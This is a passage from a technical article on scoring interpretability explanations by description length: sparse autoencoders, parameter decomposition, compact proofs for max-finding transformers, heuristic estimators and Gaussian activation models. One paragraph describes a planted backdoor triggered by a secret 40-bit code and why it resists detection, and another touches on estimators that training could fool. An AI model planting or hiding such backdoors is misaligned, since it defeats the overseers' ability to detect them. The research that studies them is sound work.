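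The opposite extreme in the comparison is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that one feature is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but it gets that figure by multiplying $B$ by $\log_2 D$. The formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006 bits. With this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest message, though by much less, and the dictionary takes fewer bits than sending the activations directly.

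The 1,405 bits also leave out the autoencoder's errors, which amount to 7 percent of the variance in the activations. A full two-part code would have to include them. If the errors have the same shape as the activations, only smaller, sending them at the same precision takes roughly 3,900 bits. That brings the total to about 5,300 bits, barely less than it takes to send the activations directly. Surprise accounting would count the errors as residual surprise.

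To choose an autoencoder by description length, the researchers fixed an error tolerance and trained autoencoders of many sizes that met it. They rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allowed and kept the autoencoder with the shortest message. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using about 5 bits per strength. The chosen autoencoder's features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Autoencoders with more active features learned small fragments or blurry patterns, and those with fewer learned something close to whole digits. The researchers themselves judged the strokes to be the most meaningful of these features.

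Minimizing description length can also conflict with minimizing the number of active features. Suppose that features $A$ and $B$ are each present on 10 percent of inputs, independently. Coding them separately takes 0.938 bits per input. An autoencoder could instead learn three features that never occur together: "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". That lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the message to 0.954 bits. If $A$ and $B$ occur together on 8 percent of inputs, the three features take only 0.685 bits. Whether a combination should get its own feature depends on how often it occurs.

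The method encodes the activations at one layer, but not the weights that produce them or the outputs that follow from them. This is MDL in Rissanen's sense, with the activations as data and the autoencoder as a model of them. The autoencoder substitutes for the layer's values but doesn't explain how the network computes them. In the MNIST experiment, the data were images, so there was no network to explain.

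### Splitting up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to explaining a given network. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output on each input, and each component should be simple. A component is simpler if it has lower *rank*, which is roughly the number of separate directions in which it reads and writes information.

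They derive these aims from a description length. If there are $C$ components, naming an active one takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and describing how strongly the input uses it takes $\alpha$ bits for each unit of its rank. For one input this gives

$$\sum_{\text{active } c} \big(\alpha \cdot \text{rank}(c) + \log_2 C\big).$$

The formula determines when two simple components should become one. Merging saves $\log_2 C$ bits whenever both are active, because one name replaces two, and adds $\alpha$ bits whenever only one is active. With 100 components and $\alpha = 8$, merging shortens the description if both are active more than about 1.2 times as often as only one is. The result depends on the researchers' choice of $\alpha$. If it is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and if it is very large, nothing merges.

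The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the components recovered the directions of the features almost exactly, but at about 93 percent of their true size. Another computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, though some components also included part of a second function. When the researchers spread the same task over two layers, more components mixed two functions. Training was also sensitive to its settings.

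The formula counts the bits needed to name the active components but not the bits needed to specify their weights. Someone could exploit this by building a lookup table, with a separate component for every input in the training data, each producing the right output on its own input, and one last component to make the sum come out right. With a million inputs, naming the active component takes only 20 bits, and the formula ignores the contents of the table. Braun and colleagues block this with a stricter requirement, that one can remove the inactive components in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Surprise accounting would block it by counting the bits needed to specify the table.

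The training objective isn't measured in bits either. Rank and the number of active components change in jumps, so the researchers replaced them with smooth approximations. They also added the output error, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

### Decomposing a language model

Two later versions of the method split the weights into smaller, rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) tests whether the inactive pieces matter by removing random amounts of them. It was applied mainly to toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that random tests miss the worst cases, so they used an optimizer to search for the most damaging removals. They applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

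The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were active at a typical position in a text. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, 2.84 with random amounts of the inactive ones removed, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the active ones kept, depending on the cutoff. The gap between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 percent of its training. Deliberate attacks, which searched for harmful removals, did far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's outputs, a standard measure of how much predictions differ, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

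Specifying which 205 of 10,000 subcomponents are active takes about 1,440 bits at each position. A uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens gives 15.6 bits of surprise, and the model's loss is 3.9 bits, so its predictions save about 11.7 bits per token. The list of active subcomponents is therefore over a hundred times longer than the savings it would have to explain. The list would add no bits if it followed from the weights and the input, but here a second trained network predicts which subcomponents matter. Surprise accounting would have to include the bits in that network, and nobody has counted them.

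One term in the method's objective does have a clear meaning in bits. A subcomponent that matters at many positions needs more precise weights, because a rounding error does harm at each position. If the harm grows with the square of the error, as it does near a good fit, each weight of a subcomponent that matters at $m$ positions needs $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 m$ bits, plus a constant. This is the BIC's penalty per parameter, with $m$ in place of the total number of data points. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the term mostly because it worked.

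These methods score an explanation of the given network, because the subcomponents and a small correction term add up to its own weights. Leaving out the correction raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. A *transcoder* instead learns a simpler function to replace part of a network. In one comparison, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on matching objectives.

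A short list of active weights can still be a poor explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that people want a short description of the computation, including how the pieces interact, and that the weights in use are only a proxy for it. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure that can include such interactions, the *compositional description length*. It adds the length of a description of how a model's parts fit together to the length of the interpretations of each part, and the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. The model's structure determines the first length, but the second depends on who interprets the model. The right way to measure the explanation's error also depends on that person's purpose. Measuring it on ordinary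 data tests only whether the explanation matches what the model does, while measuring it during interventions on the model's parts tests whether the explanation has the causes right.

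## How the score relates to compact proofs

Compact proofs bound a network's performance with much less work than checking every input. They are scored on their length and on how tight the bound is. ARC funded the first experiments on compact proofs, and Hilton published his post on surprise accounting alongside that work.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network is a transformer, the design behind language models, with only one layer and one attention head. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5 percent of the $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million possible ones. On average, the networks answer correctly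 on 99.92 percent of all inputs.

An attention head gives every position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of what it reads at those positions. In these networks the score rises steadily with the size of the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Deleting the part of the scores that depends on position changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

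They turned this description into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that the network's true accuracy is at least that number, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the weights, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measured tightness by dividing the proved accuracy by the true accuracy. The length includes only the work of checking the proof, not the time someone spends studying the network or searching for the proof.

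### From brute force to a few million operations

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which establishes the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations. The trivial proof takes no computation but establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. Anyone can get a proof in between without understanding the network, by running it on half of the inputs and counting the right answers. A proof contains some insight only if it establishes a higher minimum accuracy than this method does with the same amount of computation.

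The cubic proof is so named because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here $64^3$. It checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the last position (where the network gives its answer), and one other. Take the input 10, 25, 40, 7. Suppose the network answers 40 when the remaining positions hold only 10s, and also when they hold only 25s. The head's output for a mixture of 10s and 25s is a weighted average of outputs the proof has already checked, so the network must answer 40 there too. Gross and colleagues proved that this holds for any network of this design. The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

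This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. The gain grows with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the cubic proof proves a bound of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

The other 100 strategies avoid going through triples of numbers. The table shows some of them, averaged over the 151 networks:

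| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Attention scores bounded without multiplying matrices | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, and also for the path around the head | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

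The proofs in the last rows take about as many operations as the sub-cubic proof because these networks are small and nobody found a way to check the copying step with fewer operations. Their advantage is that the number of operations needed to check the attention scores grows more slowly with the size of the network.

The averaging trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose two parts of a network contribute $k$ and $-k$ to the same score, where $k$ depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to add the lowest value of one, 0, to the lowest value of the other, −10, although no input produces both. The proof avoids this loss if it first moves the average effect of $k$ from one part to the other. Choosing which part to average over requires knowing which parts of the network vary with which numbers.

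### Small errors in the worst case

The shorter proofs lose accuracy mostly because of terms that are tiny in practice. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is almost entirely a single pattern, "larger numbers score higher", which is about 620 times stronger than the next. When the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise.

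A proof has to show that this noise can't change the answer. For the network they studied most closely, the table gives several bounds on how much the noise could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores. Increasing a number by one, say from 30 to 31, raises its attention score by about 7 in the same units.

| How the proof bounds the noise | Largest possible effect | In steps of one number |
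|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Never multiply, best method found | 97 | 14 |
| Never multiply, simplest method | 2,732 | about 400 |

With the bound of 97, the proof has to allow for a number 13 below the maximum getting as much attention as the maximum. Only about 40 percent of inputs have a maximum at least 14 above all the other numbers. The network behaves the same way whichever bound is used, but its proved accuracy is 29 percent with the bound of 97 and 78 percent with the bound of 5.67.

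Such errors grow because a proof must allow for the case where they all add up in the same direction. For example, if a hundred errors of size 0.01 have unrelated signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but it could be 1, and a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to use 1. In a deeper network, the worst case for one layer is the starting point for bounding the next. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors stay small.

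### Shorter proofs and understanding

The researchers measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting its *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers it must get by running pieces of the network as black boxes. The brute-force proof looks up 64 outputs for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof looks up the entries of five tables. Shorter proofs generally had fewer unexplained dimensions, and so used more understanding by this measure.

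The researchers also learned about the network from a proof that worked. Replacing the path around the attention head with its average barely changed the bound, so that path can't depend much on the last number in the input. Where they failed to shorten a proof, they usually didn't understand that part of the network, and the copying step is the main example.

There is also some evidence that a more accurate description gives a tighter bound at the same proof length. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks in which that pattern dominated more. In the class of proofs with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the bound between networks. Across all the strategies, though, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because they were shorter and discarded more of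 what the network does.

A score based on proofs also rules out an explanation that only restates what the network computes. Jason Gross, who led the work, said in a podcast interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that one could compress a network that computes the maximum perfectly to the statement that it does so, which leaves out how. In a proof, this statement is the claim, and the length comes from showing that it holds for the network's particular weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of interpretability methods, recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they can test a causal explanation found by any other method.

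### What changes when both scores are in bits

The Alignment Research Center treats proof length as the analogue of the surprise of the explanation, and tightness as the analogue of residual surprise. Hilton's circuit shows how far the analogy goes. We can compare what each of his explanations leads a reader to expect with what it would allow a prover to guarantee:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Inputs expected to give TRUE | Inputs guaranteed to give TRUE |
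|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 128 | 0 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 192 | 1 |
| Also how the NOTs match | 16 | 200 | 2 |
| Also how the ANDs and ORs match | 23 | 256 | 256 |

A prover who knows only about the NOTs has to allow for every other gate being an AND. Each half of the circuit would then be TRUE on just one input, and the NOTs ensure only that the two inputs differ, so the prover can guarantee TRUE on only 2 inputs. The guarantee jumps to 256 when the explanation is complete, while the expected number rises gradually. This gradual rise makes it possible to give partial credit to an unfinished explanation.

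Converting a proved accuracy bound into residual surprise takes an extra assumption, because the bound is a guarantee rather than a prediction. For example, every network has an accuracy of at least 0 percent, but if we read that bound as a forecast that the network always fails, the first correct answer would be infinitely surprising. If we use each proved bound as the probability that the network answers correctly, the residual surprise is about 0.07 bits per input with the cubic proof and 0.51 bits with the 70.2 percent bound. For someone who expects a random guess among 64 answers, it is 6 bits. Over the 384,000 training examples, the totals are about 28,000, 196,000 and 2.3 million bits.

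The lengths are still in operations, and nobody has settled how many bits an operation should count for. If it counts for more than about 0.005 bits, the sub-cubic proof has a lower total than the cubic proof, and if it counts for less, the cubic proof has the lower total. Brute force has a lower total than the cubic proof only if an operation counts for less than about two ten-billionths of a bit. Proof researchers don't need such a rate, since they can plot length against tightness and look for proofs that no other proof beats on both. But the plot doesn't determine which of those proofs is the best explanation, and a search by gradual adjustment needs a single number to improve.

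Unexplained dimensions are closer than operations to Hilton's count of free parameters, but they give an odd result here. The cubic proof greatly reduces computation, but its five tables have 12,800 entries, while the whole network has only 8,320 weights. Gross draws the same distinction, noting that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input and may use a description larger than the network.

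### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

In January 2024 Gabriel Wu, then a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for a network of the same design that finds the largest of ten numbers. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), his draft, estimates the network's *soft accuracy*, the average probability it gives to the correct answer. For simplicity, he used only inputs whose ten numbers are all different.

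The method follows the same path through the network as the cubic proof. For each possible value of the maximum, it does the following:

1. It works out how the attention scores are distributed, both for the maximum and for a typical other number. Up to rounding, this is exact.
2. It turns the scores into weights, assuming that the scores of the nine other numbers are independent draws.
3. It adds up four contributions to the score of each possible answer, treating them as independent.
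4. It estimates from these the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

The overall estimate averages over the possible values of the maximum. To keep the calculation manageable, Wu stored each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its ten equal slices. A proof has to bound the noise in the worst case, whereas these distributions include it at its actual size, and the independence assumptions let errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

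The heuristic estimate of soft accuracy was 99.992 percent, 0.002 percentage points above the true value of 99.990 percent. Gross and colleagues studied networks that were about 99.9 percent accurate. For inputs of ten numbers, their proofs gave average lower bounds of 91.4 percent with the cubic strategy, more than 8 points below the true accuracy, and 67.4 percent with the sub-cubic one. The comparison is loose, because Gross and colleagues used a different measure of accuracy, different networks and inputs that could repeat a number.

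A network that is almost always right is an easy test, because an estimator that assumed high accuracy would also score well. Wu therefore added random noise to every weight and compared the estimates with measured accuracy for 100 of the resulting networks. The estimates tracked the measured values but were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Dividing the distributions into more slices consistently lowered the estimates, so the coarse slices probably cause some of the excess.

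Even 99.992 percent would be false as a guarantee, because it is above the true value. A correct proof can't make this mistake, whatever its author has overlooked. Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), describes most proofs as the special case of such estimates in which every step is logically sound. Other estimates often have no provable limit on their error, which can be enormous. The thesis estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids by assuming that the nine boxes are valid and that the 18 rows and columns are independent constraints. This gives about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. Much of the gap arises because, across three side-by-side boxes, two valid rows force the third to be valid. The same holds for columns, so only 12 of the 18 constraints are needed. Correcting for this raises the estimate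 to about $3 \times 10^{19}$, but a reader could not have told from the first estimate alone that it was so far off.

Wu did not compute the total surprise of his explanation. He thought it should be no more than the amount of selection that training could have done, which he put at roughly the number of weights, and he strongly suspected that his explanation exceeded this. A rough count supports his suspicion. His network has 8,512 weights, and the tables his method reads have 13,632 entries, so if an entry takes as many bits as a weight, the explanation takes 1.6 times as many bits as the network. Wu suggested starting from a simple guess about each distribution and counting only the bits needed to correct it, but he wasn't sure this would be enough. So the best estimate anyone has made for this task may still be a poor explanation by the score.

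### Proofs for harder tasks

The networks in these experiments contain no ordinary neurons, which apply a bend or cutoff to their input. Two later studies include them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied a network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. They found that each neuron computes the area of one thin box under a curve. Together the boxes approximate an integral, and the network's answer is right as long as that integral is positive.

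This explanation makes the proof very short. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of inputs, while the proof for this part of the network takes roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs. That is about the minimum, since a checker has to read all the weights and inputs. But Gross told Filan that the bounds are "kind of bad". Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and the errors cancel more than anyone can explain. An estimator that presumed independence would predict some of this cancellation without further explanation. The rest would count as residual surprise until somebody found a reason for it.

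Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross (2024) studied networks that learn group operations, which combine symmetries such as rotations or reorderings. They wrote down an idealized network that provably gives the right answer by a margin, then bounded how much the trained network differs from it. According to Gross, proving the idealized network correct takes almost no computation, and essentially all of the computation goes into bounding the differences. The same error-bounding techniques worked in all three studies, which suggests that they don't depend much on the task.

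In early 2025 Gross was advising a project on language models that used *crosscoders*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would assume that the crosscoder's features describe the network perfectly, then bound the error by checking each pair of features for interactions. That takes about one run of the network per pair, rather than one per input. A dictionary of 25,000 features, the size of the GPT-2 autoencoder mentioned earlier, would need about 625 million runs, so the method would save no computation on a dataset with fewer inputs than that. Gross expected that a full proof would give a useless bound unless there were nearly as many features as data points. The project therefore aimed to find which interactions would add the most error to a proof, and to use that to decide what to study next.

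### Can proofs scale?

ARC thinks worst-case error terms make provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a model with a few billion weights is already far too large for verification tools. He adds that computers round their numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the machine that runs the model. Gross and colleagues left this gap between exact and rounded arithmetic to future work but thought existing techniques could close it.

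Even Gross, who still pursues proofs, doesn't expect them for the large models deployed today, except by running a model on nearly every input and merging a few inputs that are almost identical. He does see a chance for high-stakes uses where a developer is willing to change the model to make a proof possible. One way is to train the model further until its noise is small enough to bound. The toy networks offer some encouragement, since they worked just as well without the position-dependent scores.

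In a large network, however, what is noise for one purpose may be essential for another, in which case it can't be trained away. Gross suggests arranging such signals systematically. Thousands of random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving this for a given set means checking every pair. If the directions followed a rule, a short argument could cover them all. He has seen no fundamental obstacle to this, but the work would be very difficult. Slides from a talk on compact proofs (Topos Institute, 2024) list the other open problems, including errors that grow exponentially with the number of layers and the need to automate both interpretation and proof writing. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, which makes proofs easier to find but doesn't reduce the length of the shortest one.

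The disagreement is about how to treat a failed proof. Gross and colleagues say that the challenges in proofs are challenges in understanding networks, so a loose bound shows where understanding is missing. ARC replies that sometimes there is nothing left to understand. If a thousand small errors cancel about as well as chance predicts, a heuristic explanation needs no bits to account for it, while a prover has to find a reason that may not exist. Both methods require an explanation when errors cancel much better than chance predicts, as in the modular addition network.

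Without a guarantee, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs another source of confidence, and Hilton hopes to get it by searching for structure so thoroughly that whatever remains can safely count as random. ARC's more recent plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to stay accurate under this training, which could otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. A proof would not have this problem, but it would cover only the exact statement proved. Gross gives the example of a proof that a second model, asked about the first model's outputs, never calls them dangerous. He doesn't regard that as proof of safety, but he thinks a short enough proof would show which parts of the model matter for safety.

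As a compromise, Gross also favors proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. He and his colleagues had already suggested heuristic guarantees as a possible way to deal with the noise. When he spoke to Filan, he was looking for someone to work out how tight the resulting bounds would be.

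## Applying the score to trained networks

Hilton scored his circuit by hand, and he knew where the pattern was because he had built it in. In a network with billions of weights, someone first has to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post sketches how a computer might find it.

### Searching during training

The search starts from a generic explanation with free parameters. In the circuit, these would be the "same" and "different" marks on pairs of wires. In a large network, they would be the parameters of an *activation model*, a probability distribution over the network's internal values. Hilton suggests a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe data as a few hidden variables plus noise. Its usual training objective is already the sum of the bits needed to state the hidden variables and the bits needed to state whatever they leave out.

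Gradient descent, which also trains the network, then adjusts the explanation's free parameters in small steps to lower the total surprise. ARC could use the finished explanation to check whether a network reached an unusual answer for the usual reasons, or to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe without running the network on particular inputs. The second use is the aim of ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

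Hilton expects that the search for an explanation will have to run alongside the network's training, partly because of backdoors. Suppose someone plants a hidden rule that changes the network's behavior whenever the input contains a secret 40-bit code. A person with only the finished network would need about a trillion random tries to hit the code, and finding the rule in the weights may be as hard as recovering a program from its obfuscated version. During training, however, the code is in the data, and the rule enters the weights through many small updates. A search that keeps pace with training has a nearly complete explanation before each update, so it only has to explain what the update changed.

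The search therefore needs access to training from the beginning, but companies often keep adapting a base model they trained long before. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan, and that it might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch. The search would also have to begin while the network is only learning to predict the next token, before it shows any of the behavior people worry about. The explanation of its low loss at that stage would have to be rich enough to adapt later.

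ARC also wants the search for explanations to take only a manageable percentage of the computation used for training. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, calls finding sufficiently specific explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple, intuitive reason to think it is tractable.

### Totals that people have computed

People have computed the total surprise of trained networks only by hand, and only for tiny ones. Nobody appears to have published a total for an explanation that gradient descent found.

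The clearest case is ARC's network with ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to point to the smaller one. It does this with two neurons that replace negative values with zero, and it gets about one random pair in 13,000 wrong. Because of the cutoffs at zero, the network divides the plane of possible pairs $(x_0, x_1)$ into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between its scores for the two answers is

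$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right whenever this difference has the right sign. ARC's researchers counted the coincidences that make this happen:

| What they checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger, in four of the wedges | 4 |
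| That $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to one part in $2^{11}$, in the other two wedges | 22 |

The residual surprise is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact, so the total is about 40 bits. Most of them come from the two wedges that contain the line $x_0 = x_1$. The network would get pairs near that line wrong if $a_0$ and $a_1$ differed much, so training probably had to make the two values nearly equal. One of the 40 bits is avoidable because swapping the two neurons gives an equivalent network. The two input weights therefore only need opposite signs, which takes 1 bit instead of 2.

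Checking the wedges one by one doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth and the checks soon take more bits than the weights do. ARC's next network has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure of this.

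The researchers have no total for a network with 432 weights that does the same task on ten numbers. A language model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger. They worked out what five of the small network's 16 main neurons compute. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. But they couldn't turn these findings into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which they would need to calculate the residual surprise.

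ARC has not published a run of its 2024 procedure on a larger network. According to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work with ARC researchers, the team moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. These networks have no learned structure, so there is much less to explain.

### A normal distribution for each layer

Oliver Daniels worked out how to score one of the simplest activation models, which assumes that the activations in each layer follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. The mean and variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair determine this distribution. The estimator uses the distribution of the inputs to calculate the means, variances and covariances that the first layer would produce. It then repeats the calculation for each later layer, treating the previous layer's activations as normally distributed with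 the calculated values. The distribution at the last layer is its prediction of the output.

As with the circuit that adds and multiplies numbers, the explanation is a table that marks which covariances to keep, here with one mark for each pair in each layer. Only these marks are free parameters, because the estimator computes the sizes of the covariances from the weights.

To get the residual surprise, one runs the network on sample inputs and adds up the surprise of each output under the predicted distribution. Daniels proposes measuring the explanation's surprise by either the number of marks or the information gain summed over the layers.

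A very small network shows how the parts fit together. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

$$a = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad b = 3x_1 - x_2,$$

and the output is $y = a - b$. This equals $2x_2$, so its true variance is 4. The estimator finds that $a$ and $b$ each have variance 10. If it treats them as independent, it predicts a variance of $10 + 10 = 20$ for $y$. Their covariance is $9 - 1 = 8$, and a mark that keeps it gives $10 + 10 - 2 \cdot 8 = 4$. With outputs rounded to two decimals, the score is:

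| | Predicted variance of $y$ | Residual surprise per output | Explanation, by number of marks | Explanation, by information gain per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 20 | 10.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of $a$ and $b$ kept | 4 | 9.69 | 1 | 0.74 |

The mark saves 0.58 bits per output. If we score the explanation by its number of marks, the mark adds 1 bit in total, so it lowers the total surprise once there are at least two inputs. If we score it by information gain, the mark adds 0.74 bits per input, which is more than it saves, so it never lowers the total surprise.

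This holds beyond the example because no calculation can make two distributions easier to tell apart, a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality. If the estimator carries the distributions forward exactly, the improvement at the output can therefore be no larger than the information added at the earlier layer. If we count both per input, a true statement about the activations can at best leave the total score unchanged. This gives a reason for Daniels's doubts about information gain, and it leaves the number of marks as the measure that a search could minimize. Because a mark is either on or off, gradient descent would need a smooth substitute, such as a value from 0 to 1 for each covariance and a penalty that increases with that value.

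A network with 12 layers of 768 activations each has 294,528 pairs of activations per layer, so marking whether the explanation keeps each pair's covariance takes about 3.5 million marks. If the explanation keeps only a few covariances, listing them is shorter, but each one takes about 22 bits because the list has to identify the pair among all 3.5 million.

The estimator's arithmetic also grows. Carrying all the covariances through one layer's weights takes two multiplications of 768-by-768 matrices, or about 900 million ordinary multiplications. Running a single input through the same weights takes about 590,000. One pass of the estimator therefore takes about as much work as running the network on 1,500 inputs, and a search must repeat the pass each time it adjusts the marks.

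An explanation can also change what the estimator treats as independent. Daniels expects the features of a sparse autoencoder to be closer to independent than individual neurons are, so a model built on features would need fewer marks. But the explanation must then include the dictionary of features. A dictionary with 25,000 features in 768 dimensions contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. If it saved 100 bits per token, the savings would match its size after about 1.5 million tokens.

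### Errors from the normal distribution

The normal distributions are exact for the small network above because it has no cutoffs, but in most networks they are not. For example, a network might apply the same cutoff twice to a normally distributed value with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing the value with zero if it is negative. The second cutoff changes nothing, so the average is 0.399 after each. But the estimator describes the result of the first cutoff by a normal distribution with mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584, which gives a 25 percent chance to negative values that can't occur. It therefore predicts an average of 0.485 after the second cutoff, about a fifth too high.

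In real networks the error is usually smaller, because each neuron adds up many inputs and the sum is closer to normal. It doesn't disappear, though. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026), an entry in a 2026 contest for estimators, found that carrying covariances forward in this way overestimates the average final-layer activations of random networks with such cutoffs. The entry corrects for this with a scale factor. Surprise accounting would have to count the bits needed to specify that factor if somebody chose it to fit the networks at hand.

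### When two layers do the same calculation

The layer-by-layer model has a worse problem, which ARC illustrates with a network of two layers. Let $h$ be a pseudo-random function that turns an input $x$ into a single bit, in such a way that no simple pattern connects $x$ to $h(x)$. The layers compute

$$x \;\rightarrow\; (x, h(x)), \qquad (x, y) \;\rightarrow\; 1 \text{ if } h(x) = y, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

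The second layer repeats the calculation of the first and checks that the results agree. They always do, so the output is always 1.

The activation model predicts a coin flip. After the first layer, it has to model the joint distribution of $x$ and the bit $y = h(x)$. The bit is 1 half the time and has almost no covariance with any part of $x$, so the model treats it as a fair coin independent of $x$. At the second layer, the estimator computes $h(x)$ from its distribution for $x$ and compares it with that coin, so it estimates that they match half the time. No mark improves this estimate, because every covariance the estimator could keep is close to zero.

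The residual surprise is 1 bit per input, or a million bits for a million inputs. But there is a simple explanation, that both layers compute the same function. Suppose $h$ is a circuit that takes 1,000 two-way choices to write down. In Hilton's reference class, pointing out that the two copies match takes 1,000 bits, so this explanation beats the activation model once there are more than 1,000 inputs. The layer-by-layer model can't use the match because it passes on only the distribution of $x$ and $y$, not how the first layer produced $y$.

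As a remedy, ARC suggests a joint model, a single distribution over the activations of all layers. In the example, it could contain one hidden variable for the value of $h(x)$. The model would draw this value once and use it for both the bit that the first layer passes on and the bit that the second layer computes. The two bits would then always agree, and the model would predict an output of 1. If the joint model is a normal distribution, it also has marks for pairs of activations in different layers. The network with 12 layers of 768 activations would have about 42 million pairs, 12 times as many as before.

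It is unclear how to find the hidden variable. Daniels didn't know how to derive a joint model from the weights, and could only suggest somehow combining a variational autoencoder with crosscoders, which are autoencoders that read all layers at once. Fitting the joint model to recorded activations is easier, because the two bits match in every recording and the fit would show this immediately.

But a fit of this kind only replaces the surprise that the output is always 1 with the surprise that two bits inside the network always agree. Measured by information gain, the agreement also adds 1 bit per input. If we count marks instead, it takes one mark and about 25 bits to identify the pair, so the total surprise would drop from a million bits to about 25, although nobody would have learned why the bits agree.

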